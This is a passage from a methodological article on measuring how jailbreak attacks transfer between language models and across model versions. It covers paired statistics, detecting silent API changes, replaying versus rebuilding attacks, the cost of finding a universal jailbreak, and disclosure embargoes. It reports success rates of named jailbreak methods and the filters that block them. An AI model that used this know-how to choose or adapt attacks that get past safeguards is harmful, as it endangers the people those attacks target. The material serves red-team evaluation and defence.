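| Fails on B | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The difference is 10 percentage points. An analysis that treats the two sets of results as unrelated gives an interval from about −4 to 24 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A paired analysis looks at the difference on each request, and the standard error is

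$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_B^2 + \text{SE}_C^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_B\,\text{SE}_C},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the results on the two targets. The interval now runs from about 1 to 19 points. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision, because it needs no new data.

For yes-or-no results, McNemar's test uses only the 20 attacks that worked on one target and not the other. If the targets were equally vulnerable, each of these attacks would be equally likely to have worked on B or on C, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. If each request has several answers, the researcher should average them for each target, then compare the averages request by request. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides paired and clustered comparisons.

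Pairing requires the results for each request, which is another reason to publish them. It also requires the same set of requests, so it doesn't work directly when two source models' conditional rates are based on different attacks.

### Why the best cell is probably too high

Abstracts often report the highest rate in a large matrix, which is probably an overestimate. Suppose all 306 cells of an 18-model matrix have a true rate of 40%, and each is measured with 50 independent requests. By chance alone, the highest cell would show about 60% and the lowest about 20%. The ordinary confidence interval for the highest cell would run from about 46% to 72% and exclude the true rate, because the formula doesn't correct for picking the highest of 306 cells.

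The bias is largest when the cells are small and their true rates are similar. It matters less for the best result in the JailbreakRadar transfer test, 99% for an attack called LAA on GPT-3.5, because with 160 requests chance could explain only a few percentage points. The row for Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest matrix is less certain because it is based on only 44 attacks. A rate of 80% in that row has an interval from about 66% to 89%, even if the attacks are independent. They probably aren't, since participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results.

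A simple safeguard is to pick the best pair using half the requests and report its rate on the other half. If no requests are left for this, the researcher can move the rate in each cell towards the averages of its row and column, moving it further when it is based on fewer attacks.

### Averaging over related targets

Adding targets makes an average more general only if the targets are different enough. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) built jailbreaks on several openly released models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each, which are copies trained further for particular tasks. They measured the share of all attacks that worked on both source and target. Attacks transferred significantly better to versions of the model they came from than to versions of other models, so five fine-tuned versions of one model are not five separate pieces of evidence that an attack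 works widely. Su and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Transfer between networks of the same design but different depths was often close to 100%.

To estimate how well an attack transfers to an unrelated model, a researcher can average the rates within each model family and then across families, leaving out the source model's family. Three of the seven target models in JailbreakRadar are Llama models and two are GPT models. AutoDAN averages 33% on the Llama models, 46% on the GPT models, 87% on ChatGLM3 and 82% on PaLM 2. Its average is 62% across these four families, compared with 51% across the seven models.

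The right average depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants to know how many users an attack could affect should weight each model by its use. For a claim about models in general, the sample size is closer to the number of families than the number of models. With four families, the individual rates, which range from 33% to 87%, are more informative than their average.

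## Recording which version was tested and detecting unannounced changes

Each column of a transfer matrix is labeled with a target model's name, but the provider can change the system behind that name, sometimes during a study.

### What a model name can hide

An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a new version. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates to the model behind the alias "chat-latest" between June 24 and November 24, 2026, so readers can't tell which version a transfer rate for that name applies to without a test date. A snapshot's name always refers to the same version, but a name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed snapshot.

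Even a snapshot keeps only part of the system unchanged. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model ID constant but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models process images. The model names stayed the same, and the company advised customers to rerun any evaluations that used images. An image-based jailbreak tested on September 24 and again on September 26 would have been run on two different systems.

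Several other things can differ under one name:

- *The system prompt.* A chat product usually has its own, and the provider can edit it at any time.
- *Input and output filters.* These can block a prompt before the model reads it, or an answer before the user sees it.
- *Account-level blocks.* If model B would give away half the endings, but the rival publisher blocks the reader's account after 30 of 50 questions, the measured rate falls from 50% to 30%.
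- *Quantisation.* A host can store the weights with fewer bits to save money, which slightly changes the answers.
- *The host.* A company that resells access to a model may send some requests to a different one.

Unofficial resellers that substitute one model for another have probably affected published research. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 papers that had used unofficial resellers of well-known models. They tested 24 endpoints (access points for a particular model) at three resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below those of the official service to nearly twice as high, so a jailbreak rate measured through a reseller may not hold for the model the reseller claims to offer.

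Resellers also change over time. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared resellers' answers with official ones and repeated the comparison 11 to 18 days later. Of 35 combinations of reseller and model, seven had switched between matching the official service and differing from it. The researchers collected new official answers each time so that they wouldn't blame a reseller for a change in the official model.

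For a closed service, a transfer rate describes the whole system on a particular date. Suppose the reader's 50 framed questions get 25 endings from B on Monday. On Tuesday the publisher adds a filter that blocks 30 of the questions, including 20 of the 25 that had worked. On Wednesday the transfer rate is 10%, although B's weights haven't changed. The 10% is the right measure of how exposed the service is, while Monday's 50% is better evidence of whether models A and B share weaknesses.

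### API results and chat products

Researchers usually test models through an API, the interface that lets programs send requests, but most people use a chat product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. They submitted each question to all the systems within seconds, so that an update couldn't affect only one side of the comparison.

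Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat products, and repeated answers agreed more often. Adding published copies of the chat products' system prompts, or changing the temperature and reasoning settings, didn't reliably close the gap. Providers don't reveal exactly which version a chat product uses, so part of the gap may come from different models.

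The nine benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, so the 3.4-point difference doesn't indicate how much jailbreak rates would differ between the API and the chat product. Jailbreak rates could differ by more, since a chat product may have filters that the API lacks. Researchers who want to make claims about the chat product should run at least a sample of their attacks there.

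### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same system. The first set can come from the released weights if the model is open-weight, but for a closed model it has to come from the same service at an earlier date. In that case, the test can detect a later change but can't show that the service was unaltered when the first set was collected.

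The test works as follows:

1. Send the same 25 or so harmless prompts to both systems and collect about ten answers to each.
2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. Average these counts within the old answers ($k_{oo}$), within the new answers ($k_{nn}$) and between old and new ($k_{on}$), and calculate $D = k_{oo} + k_{nn} - 2k_{on}$. If the system hasn't changed, $D$ should be close to zero.
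4. Pool all the answers, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate $D$. Repeat this many times. If very few random divisions give a $D$ as large as the real one, conclude that the systems differ.

In simulations with five open models, the test detected a typical change about three times in four (median power 77.4%) with an average of ten answers per prompt. The changes were quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much less likely to detect a change only from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

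In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, even though the researchers counted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as faithful. One host's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the released model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A difference in outputs doesn't prove that a host has swapped the model, because honest hosts also use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusted the test of Gao and colleagues to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, the adjusted test never caught a host that answered 10% of them with another model. Substitution on that scale can greatly inflate the measured attack success rate for a robust target. If attacks succeed 2% of the time on the real model and 50% on the substitute, the measured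 rate would be 6.8%.

*API-TAIL* proposes a different test that uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. It adjusts for temperature and counts the answers that still look unusual. The test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but it can't check a closed model because it needs the weights.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its most likely next tokens. In December 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them for a test that sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token. The values vary a little between identical requests, so the test repeats the request and averages each token's log-probability before and after a possible change. With $m$ tokens, the test statistic is

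$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\bar a_i^{\,\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{new}}\big|,$$

and random regrouping again shows whether it is larger than chance would explain.

On small open models, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training) on a single example. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but no provider they contacted gave details. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities.

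*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) presents a test that needs only text. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly equally likely. At temperature 0, even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and a model that used to alternate between two answers then always gives the same one. To find border inputs, the experimenter sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The experimenter then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and at every check compares them with three new answers to each.

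Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In 23 days of daily checks at 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. One matched a host's public notice that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. But they found no border inputs at 22% of the 131 endpoints they searched, and the test needs a very low temperature and a visible first token. OpenAI doesn't offer log-probabilities or a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, so neither of these two cheap tests can be run on it as designed.

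The remaining option is to compare simple properties of the text, as Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) did in *You've Changed*. They had models write thousands of short reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as word count and sentiment. They compared each feature using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the gap between the shares of old and new texts with at most 100 words. With 11,000 texts in each sample, the test on word count almost always detected a 3-percentage-point difference in the share written by another model, but never a 2-point difference. The method also detected altered system prompts from the sentiment of 3,000 book reviews.

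| Test | What it needs | New answers per check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | About 250 | Small precision changes, occasional substitution |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | About 10, one token each | Changes that leave the first token alone |
| Border inputs | Text at very low temperature | 15, one token each | Changes that leave the first token alone |
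| Text statistics | Text | Thousands | Changes that affect few texts |

### Filters that act only on attacks

The biggest gap for a transfer study is one that all these tests share when they use harmless prompts. Suppose the provider adds a filter that blocks jailbreaks and never acts on any of the test prompts. For every test prompt $x$ and answer $y$,

$$P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x),$$

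so the old and new answers come from identical distributions. Extra samples can't help, because there is no difference to find. The transfer rate could fall from 50% to zero without any sign in the harmless answers.

Changes in refusals can also be limited to one subject. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat encyclopedia text on 421 topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more of the text about Israel, with no announcement from OpenAI. The log-probability researchers, who were also querying GPT-4.1 that month, detected no changes at any of their 19 OpenAI endpoints. Both results could be right, since a filter on one topic wouldn't affect the answer to the prompt "x", although the monitoring also ignored small shifts by design.

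A transfer study therefore needs to repeat some of its actual attacks. Gao and colleagues' method can also use attack prompts, but comparing success rates on a fixed set of attacks is enough for most studies.

### A protocol for a transfer study

1. Use a snapshot where one exists. If only an alias is available, record what it pointed to, if the provider says, and keep the study short.
2. Log every request with its time, route, host, account and full settings, including the system prompt and reasoning effort. Save the raw answer and any error message, and record filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals.
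3. Mix the targets and attack methods throughout the study. If the reader tests B in March and C in April, a change in April could look like a difference between the models.
4. Run a set of harmless control prompts at the start and end, and daily if a cheap test is available, which helps to date a change.
5. Run a fixed set of attacks and their plain requests at the start and end, with the same number of tries. Include attacks that failed in a pilot run as well as ones that worked, so that the rate can move in either direction. Take the starting rate from a new run, because some of the pilot successes will have been lucky.
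6. Run the same prompts on an open-weight model stored on the researchers' own computers, with its software and settings fixed.

The open-weight model can't change without the researchers' knowledge, so it serves as a control. If B's rate falls from 50% to 30% while the control's rate stays at 40%, the cause is probably on B's side. If the control's rate also falls by 20 points, the likely cause is the judge or the test code. The judge is often a closed model that can change too, so it is worth rescoring the saved answers from the start of the study with the judge's final version.

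| Harmless prompts on B | Attacks on B | Attacks on the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Changed | Same | A filter, or another change specific to attacks |
| Changed | Changed | Same | B's model, settings or system prompt |
| Changed | Same | Same | A change with no detectable effect on these attacks |
| Same | Changed | Changed | The judge or the test code |

A result of "same" means only that the test found no difference. If B starts refusing ordinary questions from the study's account but not from another, the cause is probably an account-level block. The fixed set of attacks must also be large enough to detect a change. With 100 attacks, if 20 stop working and 5 start working, McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.4% that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven.

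If the model changes during testing, researchers should report the results from before and after the change separately and rerun any comparison that spans it. If they can't date the change, they should report both the starting and final rates instead of an average, which might describe neither version.

### When a provider retires a snapshot

Pinning a snapshot works only while the provider still offers it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after six months' notice, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, 2027, after three months' notice.

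Before a provider shuts down a snapshot, researchers should run the fixed attacks, plain requests and harmless prompts on both the snapshot and its replacement, on the same days and with the same judge. This overlap measures the difference between them directly. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a jump in the rate came from the new version or from something else that changed between tests. They should keep the two versions' results separate even when the provider recommends the new model as a replacement, because attacks may succeed much more or less often on it.

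After OpenAI shuts down a snapshot, nobody can run new attacks on it or repeat old ones, except any customers to whom OpenAI sells dedicated capacity. If the researchers saved the model's answers to both failed and successful attacks, others can still check the judge's verdicts or apply a stricter criterion.

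## Following the same attacks across successive versions

Researchers can find out how an update affects known attacks by trying the same set on the old and new versions of a model. Suppose the reader of detective novels has saved 100 framed questions, including some that failed, and sends them to the spring and autumn versions of model B.

| | Works on autumn version | Fails on autumn version | Total |
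|---|---|---|---|
| Works on spring version | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Fails on spring version | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Of the 50 attacks that worked on the spring version, 30 still work on the autumn version, so retention is 60%. The *new-success rate* is the share of attacks that work on the later version among those that failed on the earlier one. Of the 50 attacks that failed on the spring version, 10 work on the autumn version, so the new-success rate is 20%.

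The attack success rate fell only from 50% to 40%, but 30 of the 100 attacks gave a different result. Accuracy on ordinary questions can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. Accuracy fell by 0.8%, while 27.9% of the answers changed.

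Researchers can measure the new-success rate only if they have also saved attacks that failed.

Evaluators should also compare retention with the repeat rate on the earlier version, because some attacks that succeed once fail on a second try by chance. Chen and colleagues made a similar check in an opinion survey by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers and the two June runs on 7.0%, compared with 27% between March and June.

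Retraining a model can also change which attacks work, even if the provider doesn't try to make it safer. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), language models trained the same way are vulnerable to different attacks.

### Replaying old attacks or rebuilding them

A *replay* study sends the same saved inputs to every version. A *rebuild* study runs the same attack method again from scratch on each version, ideally with the same limit on attempts, judge and helper models. Replay is the right test of whether a provider's patch stops the jailbreaks people are copying from the internet. Rebuilding is better for estimating the risk from an attacker willing to look for new jailbreaks.

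A falling replay rate may mean only that the old prompts no longer work. Suppose the rival publisher trains the autumn version of B to recognise the reader's roundabout framing, and the replay rate falls from 50% to 5%. If the reader then spends an afternoon on a different framing and again gets half the endings, the training has blocked one framing without making B any harder to attack.

Old attack prompts tend to work less well on a new version, even one that hasn't been patched against them, because attackers chose wordings that worked on the old version. A new version with just as many weaknesses in different places would resist most of them. Researchers can test for this by also building attacks against the new version and trying them on the old one.

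| Built against | Tried on spring version | Tried on autumn version |
|---|---|---|
| Spring version | 50% | 15% |
| Autumn version | 15% | 50% |

A replay study would include only the first row, where success falls by 35 points. The second row shows an equal fall in the other direction, so neither version is safer overall. If the attacks built against the autumn version had instead worked 20% of the time on that version and 40% of the time on the spring version, both designs would suggest that the autumn version was harder to attack.

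In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used both designs on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. An automated search evolved new attacks against each model in three separate runs. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 the least, and every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. When Mitra replayed the evolved prompts on other generations, they succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Attacks evolved against the model being tested succeeded much more often, at rates the paper's figures place somewhere between 11% and 35%.

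The replay rates may understate retention because the replayed set can include prompts that never worked. This kind of search keeps the best prompt of each type even if it failed. The criterion for success matters more for replayed attacks than for rebuilt ones. An earlier version of the paper counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made the rates for rebuilt attacks two to three times as high and overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16. Because there were only three runs per model, Mitra doesn't claim that the differences between generations are statistically significant.

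### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Early evidence that prompts become less effective over time came from the "DAN" family of jailbreaks, which users kept rewriting. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that newer versions of the prompt succeeded more often than older ones, and that the newest succeeded in all 200 attempts. The paper attributes this to OpenAI having begun to block the older patterns. But the older prompts may have been weaker from the start, and testing them on an earlier version of ChatGPT would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

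Chen and colleagues ran a small replay study. They combined AIM, the most upvoted prompt in a large public collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks, with 100 sensitive questions. They sent the resulting prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of two models and labelled every answer by hand. The table gives the share of questions each version answered directly.

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
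| GPT-4, plain questions | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain questions | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% |

On GPT-4, net transfer fell from 57 to 26 percentage points. Retention was between 12% and 40%, since one can't tell from the overall rates how many of June's 31 successes were also successes in March. On GPT-3.5 it was exactly 96%, because the attack had worked on every question in March. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's update made it more robust to jailbreaking than GPT-3.5's did. But they tested only one prompt, the most popular jailbreak on the internet. A provider has more reason to block that one than any other, so the fall on GPT-4 may be poor evidence about less famous attacks.

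Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) replayed many more prompts in *Do Anything Now*. They chose 55 from 11 groups of related jailbreaks circulating online, combined each with 390 questions and asked each combination five times, which gave 107,250 answers. They also sampled 129 prompts from smaller groups. The table gives the results for three snapshots of GPT-3.5.

| Snapshot (2023) | Plain questions | 55 main prompts | Best main prompt | 129 other prompts |
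|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The jailbreaks' success rate barely changed between March and June, much as Chen and colleagues had found for AIM on GPT-3.5. In November it fell sharply, to about 31 points below the rate for plain questions, which the model still answered as often as before.

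Shen and colleagues also attached the prompts that no longer worked to harmless questions such as "what is the result of 1 + 1". The November snapshot refused those too, so it was apparently reacting to the jailbreak text itself. The researchers suspect an undisclosed safeguard is the cause, and the unchanged baseline fits that explanation better than a general increase in caution.

The researchers then reworded the old prompts automatically, an approach between replaying old attacks and building new ones. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. Part of that increase came from extra tries, since it took about seven to ten rewordings on average to exceed 10.3%. Many old prompts could therefore work again once reworded, but the reworded prompts still succeeded much less often than the originals had in March. Either the safeguard also detected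 some of the reworded prompts or the rewording had made them less effective.

### Retests from 2024 onwards

In the 2025 edition of *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. On February 16, OpenAI switched the GPT-3.5 alias from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one. Every attack except PAIR then tended to do worse. The update largely stopped the human-written prompts and most attacks that disguise the request, while PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz (which randomly changes existing jailbreaks) stayed fairly stable.

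The human-written prompts are fixed texts, so Chu and colleagues replayed the same ones at each date. PAIR and TAP write new prompts using the target's answers, and the paper doesn't say whether these searches were rerun each time. If they were, the stable rates mean that the new version was about as easy to attack as the old one. If saved prompts were replayed instead, the rates mean that those prompts kept working, perhaps because they are more varied and natural than the famous templates.

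The GPT-4 alias pointed to the same snapshot throughout, and its results changed little, so a change in the judge or the questions probably didn't cause the fall on GPT-3.5.

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen on several kinds of attack. Its jailbreak tests used GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, which adapt their prompts to the target's answers, so the attacks were rebuilt for each version. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best, ahead of the June 2023 and January 2024 snapshots. The old prompts in Shen and colleagues' study had stopped working on the same November snapshot. Since rebuilt attacks also did worse on it, the age of those prompts can't explain the whole fall in their success rate.

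The same snapshot did worst on *misclassification*, where small changes to a prompt make the model give a wrong label. The researchers tested this by replaying existing datasets. When asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, the snapshot was right 18.9% of the time without an attack and 3.8% when an attack altered the instructions. The other two snapshots scored 87.4% and 74.2% without an attack, and 55.6% and 43.0% with one.

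The attack reduced the November snapshot's accuracy by a larger share than the others' but by fewer percentage points, because its accuracy was so low to begin with. The researchers found that this snapshot often ignored the required answer format, so its poor result partly reflects trouble following instructions rather than a special weakness to attacks. They suggest that OpenAI's new safety systems may have harmed other abilities. As evidence, they report that extra safety training made a small Qwen model more resistant to jailbreaks but less accurate on three of the five classification datasets.

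In other model families, newer versions weren't consistently harder to jailbreak:

- The January 2024 version of GPT-4 resisted all three attacks best, while the April version that followed did worst against GPTFuzz.
- The newest GPT-4o resisted jailbreaks better than earlier versions.
- The smallest Qwen model improved over time. The newest 32-billion-parameter version refused plain requests most often but resisted attacks less well than its predecessors.
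- Nearly every Llama version appeared to refuse almost all plain requests, even the original Llama, which Meta released without chat safety training. Some of those "refusals" were probably just useless answers, so the Llama comparison may partly measure ability.

Liu, Cong and colleagues also retested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week, but only for misclassification, because running every attack weekly would have taken too long. The weekly results therefore don't measure jailbreak retention. The GPT-3.5 scores shifted in the week of the February 2024 switch.

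In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *JailMeter* that attacks succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same family. They built the attacks with 11 methods for 60 harmful questions, using Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini wherever a method needed a model to work on. They tested the attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models and ordered the results by release date. The researchers interpreted the decline as a sign of better safety training.

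This was essentially a replay study, so the decline could also mean that attacks built on older models suit newer ones less well. But some small models had low rates because they couldn't follow complicated jailbreak instructions. Greater ability should make attacks more likely to succeed on newer models, so the improvement in safety could be larger than the decline suggests. Rebuilding even a few of the attacks on the newest models would help separate these effects.

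A replay rate of zero can also come from a filter. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), which introduces a new jailbreak method, followed up its main evaluation from May 2026 with a test on GPT-5.6 Sol. Four older attacks all scored 0% on 50 requests. For two of them, OpenAI's filters blocked the very long prompts before the model could read them, so those zeros don't measure the model's own resistance. The paper's new method did much worse than on earlier models but still worked some of the time.

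*REPRO* (2026), which presents an automated attack method, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation. It infers that updates leave shared weaknesses in place. But the researchers didn't measure the rate systematically, and "minimal adaptation" means some attacks were changed between versions. Readers can't compare the observation with a replay rate without knowing how many tries the adaptation took.

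### When the newest model is the easiest to break

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study that used a panel of five judges, first compared two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A revised version added the newer Fable 5.1. Franco tested each model with two attack methods, TAP and PAP, on the same 7,826 harmful requests, making 15,652 attempts per model. PAP has a language model rewrite each request once using persuasion techniques, without feedback. Franco generated new attacks for Fable 5.1 instead of replaying the old ones.

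| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was the most robust overall, and its successor, Fable 5.1, was the least. For TAP, much of Fable 5's advantage came from giving no answer. For persuasion, the gap between the two models remains large even among answered attempts. An empty answer still protects the user's intended victims, so the rates over all attempts are better for judging exposure, while the rates over answered attempts help explain where the protection comes from.

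The main weakness of the comparison is that the attacker also changed. A Qwen3 32B model wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer Qwen3.8 27B model wrote those on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally for both methods, but success rose far more for persuasion (PAP) than for TAP. That argument isn't decisive, because PAP gives the attacker only one chance to write a convincing prompt, so better writing might help PAP more. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size, and notes that attacking Fable 5 with the newer model would settle the question.

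The ranking also depends on how many judges must agree. Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 at a threshold of one or two votes instead of four.

A single rate per version would also hide improvements within categories. TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1, even though its overall rate rose. A provider deciding whether an update is safe to release needs the results by category as well as the overall rate.

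### Time and cost to break

Another approach is to measure the effort needed to find a working jailbreak. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described one such measure in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. The institute's team looks for *universal jailbreaks*, reusable methods that get accurate harmful information across many requests. Finding one took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

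In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its software combined known jailbreak techniques into a large range of attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

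A simplified calculation shows where such figures can come from. If building and testing a candidate attack costs $c$, and a share $q$ of candidates turn out to be universal, the expected cost of finding one is

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{c}{q}.$$

If each candidate costs $2 and one in 100 succeeds, the expected cost of a successful attack is $200. If 3,000 candidates all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate $q$ is about 0.1%, so the expected cost is at least about $2,000. Testing more candidates without success would raise that minimum even if the model stayed the same. A figure such as "more than $14,000" therefore depends partly on how many candidates the researchers tested, and two models with that result may differ greatly in robustness.

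Measuring the time or cost needed to break each version stays informative for longer than replaying a fixed set of attacks, because the attacker can drop prompts that no longer work. Once the replay rate reaches zero, it can't show whether the next version is harder to break, but the time or cost can keep rising.

The disadvantage of measuring effort is that it depends on the attackers as well as the model. The 10-minute result excludes the time other people spent developing the attack, which was public and already known to the institute's team. Davies calls the measure rough and says attackers develop more sophisticated methods as defences improve. FAR.AI's dollar figures apply to a low-effort attacker using its own software and aren't market prices. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

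Better tools can hide an improvement in the model. Suppose a team needs two hours to break the spring version of B in April and two hours to break the autumn version in October. If the team's October tools break the spring version in 20 minutes, the autumn version is about six times as hard to break. Retesting an old version with the current tools is the best way to make such results comparable. Researchers who report costs should also report the number of queries and tokens, because a fall in prices would make a model look easier to break.

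The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the kind of harm. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for certain biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Comparisons between versions have to use the same kind of harm and the same definition of a working jailbreak.

A single search gives a very uncertain estimate of how long it takes to find a jailbreak. If the chance of finding one were the same in every minute of searching, one seven-hour search would be consistent with an average of about 2 to 276 hours. For a 10-minute search, the range would be about 3 minutes to 6.6 hours. If two models were equally hard to break, one search of each would still give times as far apart as 10 minutes and seven hours about 5% of the time. Several searches per version, by people who haven't seen each other's results, would give a much better estimate.

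## Estimating what disclosure and patching do to a rate

A saved attack may stop working because somebody told the provider about it, or because the provider updated the model for unrelated reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know when the provider learned of the attack, when the public did, and when the provider changed something.

### From private report to retest

Suppose the reader of detective novels tells the rival publisher about the framing that gets endings out of model B. They agree on an *embargo*, a period in which the reader won't publish the attack so that the publisher has time to fix the problem.

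| Date | Event | Attacks that work on B |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The reader tests 50 framed questions | 25 of 50 |
| March 3 | The reader reports the framing privately, and the embargo begins | 25 of 50 |
| March 20 | The publisher adds a filter | 2 of 50 |
| April 15 | The embargo ends, and the reader publishes the questions and the 50% rate | 2 of 50 |
| May 10 | Another researcher tests the published questions | 2 of 50 |

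The 50% rate was correct on March 1, but anyone who takes it as B's exposure in April overstates the risk more than twelvefold. A researcher who first tests B in May finds 4% and may conclude that attacks built on A hardly work on B, which understates how well the framing transferred before the fix. Both rates were accurate when measured, so a published rate should come with the dates of the test, the report and the fix.

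The date of the fix is often unknown. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak. When Barton-Cooper reported one to xAI in October 2025, xAI sent only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Other researchers post jailbreaks on social media without an embargo, so attackers can use them before the provider has a fix.

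These agreements can also distort comparisons between models. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Suppose A's publisher learns of the framing and blocks it, while B's publisher never hears of it. A later rerun would find that the attacks still work on B but hardly ever on A, their source, leaving almost nothing in the denominator of the conditional transfer rate.

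### Blocking the text or the method

An *exact-text patch* blocks the particular wording that somebody reported, while a *method-level patch* also stops new wordings of the same technique. Retesting the published prompts can't distinguish between them, because both patches stop those prompts. The test is to compare the published prompts with fresh variants of the same method, as in this invented example:

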